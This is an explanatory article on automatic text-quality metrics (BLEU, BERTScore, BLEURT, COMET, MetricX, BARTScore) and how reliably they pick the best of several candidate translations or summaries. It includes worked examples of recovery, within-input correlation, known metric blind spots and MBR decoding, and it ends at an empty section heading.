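# Automatic metrics for ranking generated text (BERTScore, BLEURT, BARTScore, LLM judges) and their reliability as selectors

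## Choosing among several texts by score

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of a generated text without a person reading it. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed *BLEU*, which became the best known, in 2002, because human evaluations of machine translation took weeks or months and developers wanted to see the effect of each day's changes. Developers used such metrics to compare the old and new versions of a whole system over a large test set. Metrics are now also used to choose among the many texts that a translation system or language model can produce for the same request. When nobody has time to read them all, the score decides which one the user gets.

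The *input* is the source text or prompt, a *candidate* is a text that a system generates for it, and the *selector* is the metric or model whose scores determine which candidate is kept. *Best-of-n* means generating n candidates for one input and keeping the one with the highest score. Some metrics measure how close each candidate is to a *reference*, a text that a person has written or approved for the same input. A *reference-free metric* uses only the input and the candidate; translation researchers also call this *quality estimation* (QE). Someone translating a new sentence has no reference, so a metric that needs one can act as selector only if something else, such as the other candidates, takes its place.

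Ranking texts by score is unsupervised in the sense that the texts being ranked have no human labels, but the metric itself may have been trained on such labels. BLEU is not trained on ratings, while BLEURT and COMET-22 were trained on scores that people had given to earlier translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), which compares metrics for the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), lists COMET-22 as supervised for that reason; its training data include ratings from 2017 to 2019. Such a metric scores new texts according to what raters liked and disliked in older ones. Those preferences may not carry over to translations by large language models, which have faults that the organisers had not met before, such as needless verbosity or an answer in the wrong language.

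### Word overlap

BLEU measures the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a reference. Each n-gram counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. This limit lowers the single-word score of "the the the the the the the" against "The cat is on the mat" from 7/7 to 2/7. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares for runs of one, two, three and four words. If the candidate's length c is no greater than the reference's length r, BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty of e^(1 − r/c), so a candidate half as long as its reference loses 63% of its score.

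ROUGE, designed in 2004 for summaries, is a family of similar counts. Some variants count shared n-grams (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*), and another uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. chrF compares runs of characters, so two forms of the same word still partly match.

All of these measure wording, so a good text can score low if its words differ from the reference's. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) gives examples from Chinese–English translation. Raters put one candidate, about falling demand on the power market if two factories closed, in the top third, but its BLEU score was 0.066 because the reference expressed the same idea quite differently. Another candidate consisted only of an untranslated Chinese name, "wrote" and a full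 stop. Raters placed it far below average, but it scored 0.707 because the reference also consisted of a name, "wrote" and a full stop. Later metrics are meant to compare meaning instead: BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore from 2019 to 2021, and, from 2023, large language models prompted to grade texts, known as LLM judges.

### From whole systems to single texts

To test a metric at the *system level*, researchers average its scores for each system over a test set and check whether the averages rank the systems in the same order as human raters do. To test it at the *segment level*, they look at its scores for single texts, each usually a sentence or a paragraph.

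Agreement between metric and human scores is usually measured by a correlation, most often Pearson's coefficient r. To compute it, one multiplies each text's deviation from the mean metric score by its deviation from the mean human score and adds up the products. Dividing this sum by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations keeps r between −1 and 1. An r of 1 means that the metric scores rise in a straight line with the human scores, and 0 means no linear relation.

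A metric can do well at the system level and badly at the segment level. For translation into English, Wei notes that BLEU's correlation with human judgement is above 0.9 for systems but below 0.5 for segments. Papineni and colleagues had expected something like this, and wrote in a footnote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only on average over a test corpus. In their example, a system loses points for writing the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" because every reference happens to say "economy of East Asia". Over hundreds of sentences, such mismatches affect all systems about equally and cancel out.

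Best-of-n selection compares candidates for a single input, so chance errors in scoring can't average out over a corpus. If an error lowers the best candidate's score enough, a worse one is selected. BLEU is especially unreliable here because it uses a geometric mean, so a candidate that shares no four-word sequence with the reference gets a score of zero. Papineni and colleagues thought this would be extremely rare in a corpus of reasonable size, but it is common in single short sentences, and programs that compute BLEU for single sentences have to smooth the counts to avoid it.

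### The human standard

Testing a selector requires knowing which candidate was best. A program can sometimes check the answer to a math or coding problem. For most other texts, the standard is the opinion of human raters, and translation researchers have worked longest on how to collect it.

In *direct assessment*, the simplest protocol, a rater reads a translation and scores it on a slider from 0 to 100. Raters differ in strictness, so the organisers correct each score for the rater's average and then take the mean over several raters.

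In *MQM*, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, professional translators mark every error in a text and give it a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and a severity. A formula then turns these marks into a score. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) use in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1, while a text too garbled to analyse gets 25. A translation with one error that changes the meaning and two clumsy phrases therefore scores 7, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst. (Others write the same number with a minus sign, so that higher is better.) Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 best balanced stable rankings with the power to tell systems apart.

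A sum of error penalties grows with the length of the text. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation* that repeating a passage with two major errors lowers its score from −10 to −20, although the translation is no worse. In their protocol, *ESA*, raters mark errors as minor or major without assigning categories, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves with their marks in view. In one example, a German version of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses a verb for putting something in. The mistake affects two words, so the rater marked it twice. A formula would have penalized it twice, but the rater gave the translation a score of 70.

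WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025. WMT (2026) then adopted a contrastive form of ESA, in which the rater sees three translations of the same input at once, much as a selector must compare candidates. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the resulting collection contains 561,481 marked error spans over 48 systems.

Human scoring is also noisy. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators score the same English–Japanese translations in several layouts. In their main campaign, two raters' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 20 points when it was shown alone and 17 when three translations were shown together. When raters scored a translation a second time, their scores differed from their earlier ones by 8 to 14 points, depending on the layout. Some of the difference between raters comes from strictness,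 which lowers all of a rater's scores without changing the order of the candidates. The rest makes the order itself less reliable. Averaging over a whole test set can smooth out this noise, but it remains a problem when one rater compares two close candidates for a single input.

Human scores also depend heavily on who the raters are. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) repeated part of WMT's 2024 English–Russian evaluation under the same ESA protocol, using native Russian speakers whose English they had verified. WMT's raters had spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked 0.65 errors per segment. The new raters spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. The additional marks may not all be correct, and the lead authors work at Yandex, whose own system was among the eight compared. Still, the new scores separated the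 eight systems into six statistically distinct groups, while WMT's scores for the same texts separated them into two.

Freitag and colleagues had found the same problem in the English–German data from WMT 2020. A human translation that ranked last of ten in WMT's original evaluation rose to third when professional translators rated the translations using MQM. A metric that looks poor against one set of ratings may look better against another, so comparisons between metrics hold only for the ratings used.

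### How much a selector gains

Given a standard, the plainest test of a selector is its *top-1 accuracy*, the share of inputs for which it picks the candidate that the standard puts first. This treats every miss alike, whether the text it picked was nearly as good or much worse. *Recovery* takes the size of the loss into account:

recovery = (selected − random) / (perfect − random)

Here "selected" is the average quality of the texts the selector picks, "random" is the average quality of candidates chosen at random, and "perfect" is the average quality of the best candidate for each input. Recovery is 100% for a selector that always picks the best text, 0% for one that only matches random choice, and negative for one that does worse than random.

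*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example of four candidates with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice has an expected quality of 0.7425, and recovery is the share of the gap between that average and the best candidate that a selector gains. If all four tie on the selector's score, the choice is random and the expected recovery is zero. If the selector picks the second-best candidate, the recovery is (0.70 − 0.7425) / (0.90 − 0.7425), or about −27%. This is worse than choosing at random, which has a one in four chance of picking the 0.90 candidate.

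With qualities of 0.90, 0.89, 0.30 and 0.20, the same second-place choice gives a recovery of 97%. Top-1 accuracy is zero in both cases. Over many inputs, the formula averages the qualities before dividing, so inputs whose candidates differ widely in quality count most, and an input whose candidates are all equally good adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator.

### Why pooled agreement can mislead

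Many validation studies report neither figure. Instead, they pool all inputs and candidates and compute a single *global correlation* between metric and human scores. An example with just four texts shows how this can go wrong.

| Input | Candidate | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A | second | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | first | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | second | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both columns have a mean of 0.5. The products of the deviations add up to 0.48 and the squared deviations to 0.50 in each column, so the global correlation is 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96, which is very high by the usual standards. Yet the selector picks the text of quality 0.8 over the one of 0.9 for input A, and the text of 0.1 over the one of 0.2 for input B, so its top-1 accuracy is zero and its recovery is −100%.

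The global correlation is high because both candidates for A are good, both for B are bad, and the scores reflect that difference. Landesberg writes each score as the average for its input plus the candidate's deviation from that average, and does the same for the qualities. The global correlation mixes the averages and the deviations, but a choice between candidates for one input depends only on the deviations, because the average is the same for all of them. Correlating only the deviations gives the *within-input correlation*, which is −1 in the example.

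Inputs vary in difficulty. Most systems can translate a short, plain sentence correctly, but nearly all of them fail on a joke. A metric can therefore achieve a respectable global correlation by detecting difficult inputs. WMT's organisers include a control, SENTINEL-SRC, that predicts the quality of a translation from the source text alone. It would be useless as a selector because it gives every candidate for an input the same score. To exclude such effects, Lavie and colleagues compare only translations of the same source text when they test metrics at the segment level.

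IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition for metrics of translated speech, also groups translations by source. Its segment-level measure is a form of Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, it is the number of candidate pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. The organisers say it measures how well a metric selects the best translation of a given source.

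A ranking can be good everywhere except at the top. If a selector swaps only the first two of Landesberg's four candidates, five of the six pairs are still in the right order and tau is 0.67, but the recovery is −27%. A selector that puts the best candidate first and reverses the other three has a tau of zero and a recovery of 100%.

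## BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers built new metrics on language models pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. They wanted to avoid BLEU's dependence on wording. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this problem with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

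BERTScore compares the words of the candidate with those of the reference and counts words with related meanings as partial matches. BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings. BARTScore measures how probable one text is given another.

### BERTScore

BERTScore is named after BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words in ordinary text. For every *token* (a word or a piece of one), BERT computes a contextual embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". Tokens with related meanings tend to get similar vectors, so BERTScore can count "foreign" and "imported" as a near match.

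BERTScore runs the candidate and the reference through the model separately. It then computes the cosine of the angle between each candidate token's vector and each reference token's vector, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. For a candidate of two tokens and a reference of three, the cosines might be:

| | Reference token 1 | Reference token 2 | Reference token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
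| Candidate token 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Candidate token 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

*Precision* is the mean of the highest value in each row, (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. *Recall* is the mean of the highest value in each column, (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.70. The usual BERTScore is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.85 × 0.70 / (0.85 + 0.70) ≈ 0.77

Recall is lower here because the candidate contains nothing close to the second reference token. If the candidate had added a detail that the reference lacks, precision would have been lower instead. The matching is greedy, so each token is matched to the most similar token in the other text, even if that token already has a match. In the example, the second candidate token is the best match for two reference tokens.

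Users can also give rare words more weight. Each token's weight is its *inverse document frequency* (idf), the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences in the test set that contain it. Suppose the second reference token is a common word with a weight of 0.5 and the other two have weights of 2. Recall then rises from 0.70 to (2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8) / 4.5 = 0.80. Weighting can change which candidate ranks first, but Zhang and colleagues found that in translation it sometimes helped a little and sometimes did not help at all.

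Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale because even unrelated sentences get fairly high cosine similarities. To make scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then rescaled each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). If b is 0.85, scores of 0.93 and 0.92 become 0.53 and 0.47. The gap is nearly seven times as wide, but the same increasing linear formula applies to every candidate, so their order doesn't change and a selector picks the same text with or without rescaling.

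Zhang and colleagues did not train BERTScore on ratings, but they used WMT's 2016 data to choose which of the model's layers to take the vectors from. They tested it on 149 translation systems from WMT 2018. The table gives some results for translation into English, with Pearson's r for whole systems and Kendall's tau for single segments.

| Source language | Systems: BLEU | Systems: BERTScore | Segments: BLEU | Segments: BERTScore |
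|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Czech | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| Chinese | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.178 | 0.264 |

BLEU's correlation with human ratings was already close to the maximum for whole systems, so BERTScore had more room to improve on single segments. Even there, its tau of 0.264 means that it ordered only about 63% of the Chinese–English pairs as the raters did, compared with 59% for BLEU.

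The paper also tests how well metrics select the best translation system. Zhang and colleagues built 10,000 artificial systems by taking each translation from a randomly chosen real system. They then repeatedly drew 100 of these and checked whether the metric ranked the same one first as the raters did. BERTScore matched the raters in 82% of draws for German–English and 17.5% for Czech–English, compared with 80% and 13.4% for BLEU and 1% by chance. Each artificial system's score is an average over a whole test set, so these results provide little evidence about how well the metrics pick one sentence out of several.

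The choice between precision, recall and F1 can greatly affect how well scores match human judgments. Across twelve systems that captioned photographs, recall had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as human ones. The correlation was only 0.32 for F1 and slightly negative for precision.

Zhang and colleagues also tested BERTScore on sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase gets a higher score than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore fell from 0.761 on ordinary question pairs to 0.685 on pairs with swapped words, while BLEU fell from 0.707 to 0.527. BERTScore still got nearly a third of the swapped-word comparisons wrong.

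Results for single texts are also less stable. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that choices such as removing common words or applying idf weights affect agreement with raters most in segment-level translation tests. Some of this variation cancels out in system averages.

### BLEURT

Zhang and colleagues wrote BERTScore's formula by hand, whereas Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained BLEURT to predict the rating a person would give. BLEURT feeds the reference and the candidate into BERT together, so the vectors for one can depend on the other. BERT also produces a single vector v for the pair, which a final layer turns into a predicted rating, ŷ = Wv + b. Training adjusts W, b and BERT's parameters to minimise the mean of (y − ŷ)², where y is the human rating.

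Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 rated translations to train on for the 2017 test, all from older systems, so they added a training stage that needs no human ratings. They made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by masking words and letting BERT fill the gaps, or by translating sentences into another language and back. They also deleted random words from about 30% of the results.

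BLEURT then learned to predict several properties of each pair of original and altered text:

- its BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values;
- the probability that translation into French or German and back would turn one sentence into the other, computed in both directions;
- whether the original implies the altered version, contradicts it or does neither;
- whether the alteration came from translating back and forth.

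They then fine-tuned the model on WMT's human ratings. When they left out one property at a time, they found that learning to predict BERTScore, entailment and the translation probabilities had improved the model, while learning to predict BLEU and ROUGE had made it slightly worse.

BLEURT agreed with raters more closely than BERTScore did in all three years of WMT data, measured by average Kendall's tau for translation into English.

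| Test year | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.324 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
| 2018 | 0.228 | 0.329 | 0.356 |
| 2019 | 0.227 | 0.320 | 0.338 |

The metrics agreed less with human ratings from 2018 onward because the ratings were noisier, which limits the agreement that even a perfect metric could reach. In 2017, WMT had collected 15 scores for each translation, making the ratings almost perfectly repeatable. The lead over BERTScore in 2019 also depended on how agreement was measured. On WMT's official measure for that year, both metrics averaged 0.336.

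Sellam and colleagues then simulated what happens to a trained metric as translation systems improve. They kept mostly low-rated translations from the 2017 data for training and high-rated ones for testing, and made the split more extreme in steps. BLEURT soon fell below BERTScore and then below BLEU when it was trained without the Wikipedia stage, but with that stage it stayed ahead until the most extreme split, which left only 11.9% of the original training data.

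Agreement with human ratings fell for all the metrics as the test translations got better, even for BLEU and BERTScore, which were not trained on the ratings. According to Sellam and colleagues, this is probably because good translations have ratings that are closer together, which makes them harder to rank. If a metric's errors stay the same size while the differences in quality shrink, it puts more pairs in the wrong order. The same thing happens to a selector when a strong model generates all the candidates.

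### COMET, MetricX and absolute scores

BLEURT compares a candidate only with the reference, while *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also uses the source text. COMET encodes the source, candidate and reference separately with a multilingual language model and averages each text's token vectors into a single vector. It multiplies the candidate's vector element by element with the source's and the reference's, and takes the absolute difference between the candidate's vector and each of the other two. A small neural network turns these values into a score.

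Like BLEURT, the main version of COMET learns an absolute score by minimising squared error on one text at a time. Its training doesn't indicate when two texts are candidates for the same input. Suppose raters gave two such candidates 80 and 82. A model that predicts 81.5 and 80.5 has a mean squared error of only 2.25, but it selects the worse candidate. A model that predicts 70 and 72 selects the better one but has a mean squared error of 100, so training favours the first model. A model can also reduce its error substantially by learning which inputs are hard and which translations are plainly bad, but neither helps it choose between two close candidates.

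Rei and colleagues also trained a version to rank, using pairs of translations of the same source. For a better candidate h⁺ and a worse one h⁻, the training loss relative to the source s is

max(0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε)

where d is the distance between two vectors and ε is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once the better candidate is closer to the source by at least ε. An identical term uses the reference in place of the source. To score a new candidate, this version takes the harmonic mean f of its distances to the source and the reference, and returns 1 / (1 + f).

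The ranking version did best on seven of the eight language pairs with English as the source. On English–German it reached a tau of 0.427, compared with 0.398 and 0.383 for two versions that predict absolute scores, 0.363 for BERTScore and 0.248 for BLEU. The ranking loss may not be the only reason, because Rei and colleagues trained the ranking version on WMT pairs from earlier years, which reflect the same kind of judgement that the test used. They trained one of the other two versions on ratings of customer-support chats and the other on the amount of editing that translations needed. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), from the company behind COMET, also describes training models to rank translations and to predict absolute scores.

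Google's MetricX metrics also predict absolute scores. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) trains mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage uses direct assessment scores, which cover nearly 50 language pairs, and the second uses mostly MQM scores, which cover only a few pairs but come from professional raters. Some training examples include a reference and others don't, so the same model can score translations with or without one.

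In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) replaced mT5 with Google's newer Gemma 3. They also added a label to each input that specifies whether to predict an MQM or an ESA score. On WMT's 2024 data, MetricX-25 agreed with raters on 55.5% of English–German pairs and 57.7% of Japanese–Chinese pairs, up from 53.2% and 53.9% for MetricX-24. Without a reference, it still reached 54.8% and 56.7%. These figures treat a tie as a third outcome, so they aren't comparable with results from tests that have no ties. For whole systems, the comparison with MetricX-24 was mixed.

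### BARTScore

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, used a language model in a different way. BART takes one text as input and generates another, token by token, with a probability for each possible next token. BARTScore uses these probabilities to score a text that already exists. For an input text x and an output text y of m tokens, the score is

BARTScore(x → y) = (1/m) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

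BARTScore is the average log-probability of the tokens in a text y, each given a text x and the earlier tokens of y. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero are better. The metric needs no human ratings.

BARTScore measures different things depending on which texts are used as x and y. The source-to-candidate score measures how likely the candidate is given the source. It needs no reference, and Yuan and colleagues use it to judge factual accuracy, fluency and coherence. The reference-to-candidate score works like precision, because it drops when the candidate contains content that is unlikely given the reference. The candidate-to-reference score works like recall, because anything the candidate leaves out is harder to predict in the reference. Yuan and colleagues average the last two scores to get an overall measure of shared meaning, which they use for translation.

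In the first two directions, the score favours candidates that are easy to predict. For example, the source "Heavy snow shut the airport until noon" might have two candidate summaries, "Snow closed the airport" and "Snow closed the airport till midday". If BART gives the four words they share probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the logarithms add up to −1.60 and the short summary scores −1.60 / 4 = −0.40. The longer summary adds "till" and "midday", which are correct but less predictable than "until" and "noon". If their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the sum falls to −5.51 and the longer summary scores −5.51 / 6 = −0.92.

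The short summary scores higher, although the longer one contains more information and is just as accurate. If "Heavy snow shut the airport until noon" were a reference, scoring in the candidate-to-reference direction could favour the longer summary, because "till midday" makes "until noon" easier to predict.

The plain version of BART did not do especially well on translation. Yuan and colleagues improved it by fine-tuning it on news summaries and then on 30,000 paraphrases. They also tried adding the phrase "such as", which had worked best on the previous year's data, and this raised its agreement with raters on German–English from 0.205 to 0.238. The phrase has no bearing on quality, so the gain suggests that the score depends partly on details of how BART continues a text.

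BARTScore's advantage was much larger on summaries. Over nine tests of qualities such as coherence and coverage, plain BARTScore had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.465, against 0.217 for BERTScore and 0.194 for ROUGE-1. Much of this lead came from one collection of summaries by seven systems. Yuan and colleagues note that these systems differed clearly in quality.

One test in the BARTScore paper comes close to actual selection. It pairs a correct and an incorrect summary sentence for each of 373 source sentences. BARTScore, after fine-tuning on news summaries, scored the correct one higher in 83.6% of cases, while people chose it in 83.9%. BERTScore did so in 71.3%, and BARTScore without fine-tuning in 68.4%. So a metric can match people at choosing between two candidates when one contains a factual error. The same fine-tuned BARTScore did much worse on another factual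 test, where its correlation with human judgements was only 0.18 on summaries from a model trained on the XSum news collection.

### The metrics on the same test

Yuan and colleagues also compared the metrics on WMT's 2019 translations into English. Each data point is a pair of translations of the same source, one of which raters scored higher than the other. The share of pairs that a metric orders correctly is (1 + tau) / 2.

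| Metric | Average tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.206 | 60% |
| BERTScore | 0.317 | 66% |
| BLEURT | 0.325 | 66% |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned and with "such as" | 0.337 | 67% |
| COMET | 0.339 | 67% |

Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly. The new metrics were clearly better than BLEU but differed little from one another, and the best of them still misranked one pair in three.

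Rei and colleagues explain that WMT kept only pairs whose ratings differed by more than 25 points on the 100-point scale. The test therefore doesn't directly measure how well the metrics rank nearly equal candidates, which a selector often has to compare. The ratings are also noisy. Two raters can easily differ by 20 points on the same translation, so some of the metrics' apparent mistakes may really be the raters'.

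The organisers of WMT 2019 had warned that metrics were poor at ranking the strongest systems, so Rei and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the top ten, eight, six and four systems for each language pair. COMET generally outperformed the other metrics on translations from English, and was better or competitive on translations into English. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test and found that BARTScore's agreement with raters declined more smoothly than that of the other metrics as they narrowed the set to the top systems.

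### Tests with known errors

A correlation doesn't show which errors a metric fails to detect. To find out, researchers take a good text, add a known error or find a version that already has one, and check whether the score drops.

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested BERTScore on sets of two correct translations and at least one faulty one. One correct translation served as the reference, and a metric succeeded if it scored the other above every faulty version. For the reference "You're crazy, aren't you?", a correct alternative was "You're crazy, right?" and a faulty one was "You're crazy, are not you?". In a small first collection, BERTScore succeeded in 75.5% of cases and BLEU in 36.2%. BERTScore did well when a mistake changed an important word, but poorly on punctuation (40%) and function words such as "or" and "not" (43%).

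Their second collection contains machine translations whose errors people had marked and then corrected, along with an independent human translation of each source. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore nearly always scored the corrected version above the faulty original. Hanna and Bojar then used the corrected version as the reference and tested whether BERTScore scored the independent translation above the faulty original.

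| Error in the machine translation | Independent reference | Corrected version as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong word order | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Untranslated word | 100% | 72.7% |

In the right-hand column, the faulty translation shares most of its words with the reference, while the correct one expresses the same content in different words. BERTScore was at or below chance for every type of error except untranslated words. BLEU did far worse, with less than 13% for every type. This setup is deliberately hard, since a reference is seldom a corrected version of one of the candidates, but the results show that similar wording can outweigh an error in a metric's score.

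BERTScore did better in a third test, on essays by learners of English. Sentences with more of their mistakes corrected got higher scores on average, but the differences were small. Sentences with one remaining error averaged 0.841, and the same sentences fully corrected averaged 0.850. Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore may be better at comparing candidates from very different systems than candidates from one system. In best-of-n, the candidates usually come from one system.

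Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021) found that several metrics built on BERT were all substantially sensitive to word overlap, a weakness much like that of BLEU and ROUGE.

Changing a single word or number can greatly alter a sentence's meaning without lowering its BERTScore much. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translated texts that express feelings, found that BERTScore did not fall enough when a word was replaced with its opposite. *FinNuE* (2025) describes a similar problem in financial texts, such as when one sentence says revenue rose by 4% and another says 40%. Many language models split numbers into digits, so they represent size poorly. BERTScore then matches "4" with "40" because they share a digit, and the score stays high.

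Learned metrics can also misjudge the severity of errors. In *DEMETR* (2022), a set of translations with inserted errors, a wrong number generally moved their scores less than a word repeated four times, though only the wrong number could mislead a reader. BERTScore was more sensitive to some minor errors than to some critical ones. A selector with this fault may choose a fluent candidate with a wrong figure over a clumsy but accurate one.

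BARTScore gives every token equal weight, so it does not explicitly distinguish an awkward preposition from a wrong date. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) proposes separating serious errors from minor ones by first producing a version of the candidate without its obvious errors. The improvement in BARTScore from the original to this version measures the serious errors, and the remaining gap between this version's score and that of a perfect match with the reference measures the minor ones.

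He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested metrics on cruder damage to human-written texts. They cut off the end, repeated passages, swapped sentences or copied the source. A metric failed if its average score did not fall as the damage increased.

The F1 version of BERTScore failed when He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries. Recall fell, as it should, but precision rose and cancelled the loss. They suspect that summaries of the same article resemble each other most at the beginning, so a candidate that loses its end keeps the words that match best. They recommend giving recall more weight. Several versions of BARTScore also failed. Every metric passed on single translated sentences, where the two human translations were nearly identical.

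All versions of BARTScore failed the repetition test. The formula gives predictable text a higher score, and a passage becomes very predictable once it has occurred. In the airport example, suppose "Snow closed the airport" appears twice in a row, and BART gives each word in the second copy a probability of 0.95. The average rises from −0.40 to −0.23, although the repetition makes the text worse.

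He and colleagues also found that the score depends on which model computes the probabilities. They built the source-to-candidate version of BARTScore on BART and on T5, another language model, and used both to score summaries by systems based on the same two models. The BART-based metric scored BART's summaries at −0.270 and those from the comparable T5 model at −0.392. The T5-based metric reversed the order, with −0.226 for T5's summaries and −0.335 for BART's. This matters most when the candidates come from different systems, because the metric may favour the system most similar to its own model.

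He and colleagues list no failures for BLEURT, but they tested it only on translation. BLEU also passed all their translation tests, although it agrees with raters less than the newer metrics do. Passing is easy because the damage was often severe and the tests compare average scores over many texts. A metric that passes can still rank the damaged text higher in many individual cases.

Developers can train some of these faults away if they know about them. Juraska and colleagues checked how often MetricX-23, the predecessor of MetricX-24, gave a damaged translation a worse score than the intact one. It did so for only 58% of translations with a part missing and 38% of those that repeated the whole text. For MetricX-24 they added artificial examples of several such faults to the training data, and the new metric got 99% right in both cases. (Repetition needed no examples of its own, as the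 model learned to detect it without them.)

Training on examples with the final punctuation mark missing brought no improvement, and accuracy on that error stayed at about 83%. Juraska and colleagues also made their test cases in the same way as the training examples, so we can't tell from the successes how the metric handles errors that nobody thought to include.

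## Selecting translations without a reference, 2021 and 2022

A system that translates a new sentence has no reference, so it can't use BERTScore or BLEURT directly to choose among its own outputs. In 2021 and 2022, researchers tested two alternatives. *Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* compares each candidate with the other candidates. *Reranking* scores each candidate against the source text with a reference-free metric.

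The usual method at the time was *beam search*, which looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model, but the most probable translation isn't always the best. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German report that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage". Beam search produced the literal "with announcement", which had a log-probability of −2.82. A human translator correctly wrote "predictably", but the model gave that sentence a log-probability of only −18.1.

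### Comparing the candidates with one another

MBR decoding uses an ordinary reference-based metric u, where u(h, r) is the score of candidate h with text r as its reference. Given a set R of texts sampled from the translation model, it chooses the candidate h that maximises the average

(1/|R|) × Σ u(h, r), summed over all r in R

Ideally, the average would cover every translation that people might write, weighted by how likely they are to write it. Nobody knows those probabilities, so MBR uses the model's probabilities and estimates the average from samples. The same samples usually serve both as candidates and as stand-ins for the reference. In decision theory, risk means expected loss, and maximizing the expected score is the same as minimizing the expected loss. Kumar and Byrne applied the rule to machine translation in 2004.

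Suppose a model produces three candidates, and the metric gives the same similarity in both directions:

| | Similarity to a | Similarity to b | Similarity to c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| b | 0.8 | – | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.7 | – | 0.60 |

MBR selects b because b is fairly similar to both other candidates. Including each candidate's similarity of 1 to itself would raise all three averages but not change their order.

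The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Scoring every candidate against every text in the set takes 900 comparisons for 30 candidates and a million for 1,000, and with a metric like BLEURT each comparison means running a large neural network.

MBR selects the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the others. This protects against translations unrelated to the source, since they seldom resemble the other candidates. But it also discards a correct translation if most of the candidates share a mistake. Suppose four of five candidates contain the literal translation "with announcement" and the fifth has the correct "predictably". If the four have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.5 to the fifth, each of them averages (3 × 0.9 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.8. The correct translation averages 0.5 and ranks last.

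Voting is a special case of the same rule. *Self-consistency* has a language model solve a math problem several times and selects the most common final answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a short proof that this is MBR with a similarity of 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones.

### Scoring each candidate against the source

Reranking scores each candidate only once, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of candidates. It does not check a score against the other candidates, so a single large scoring error can determine which translation is selected.

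A reranker can also combine several metrics in a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f is one metric's score. Developers tune the weights on older sentences that have references, so that the selected translations score as high as possible on a reference-based metric. The reranker then needs no references for new sentences.

### MBR with BLEURT

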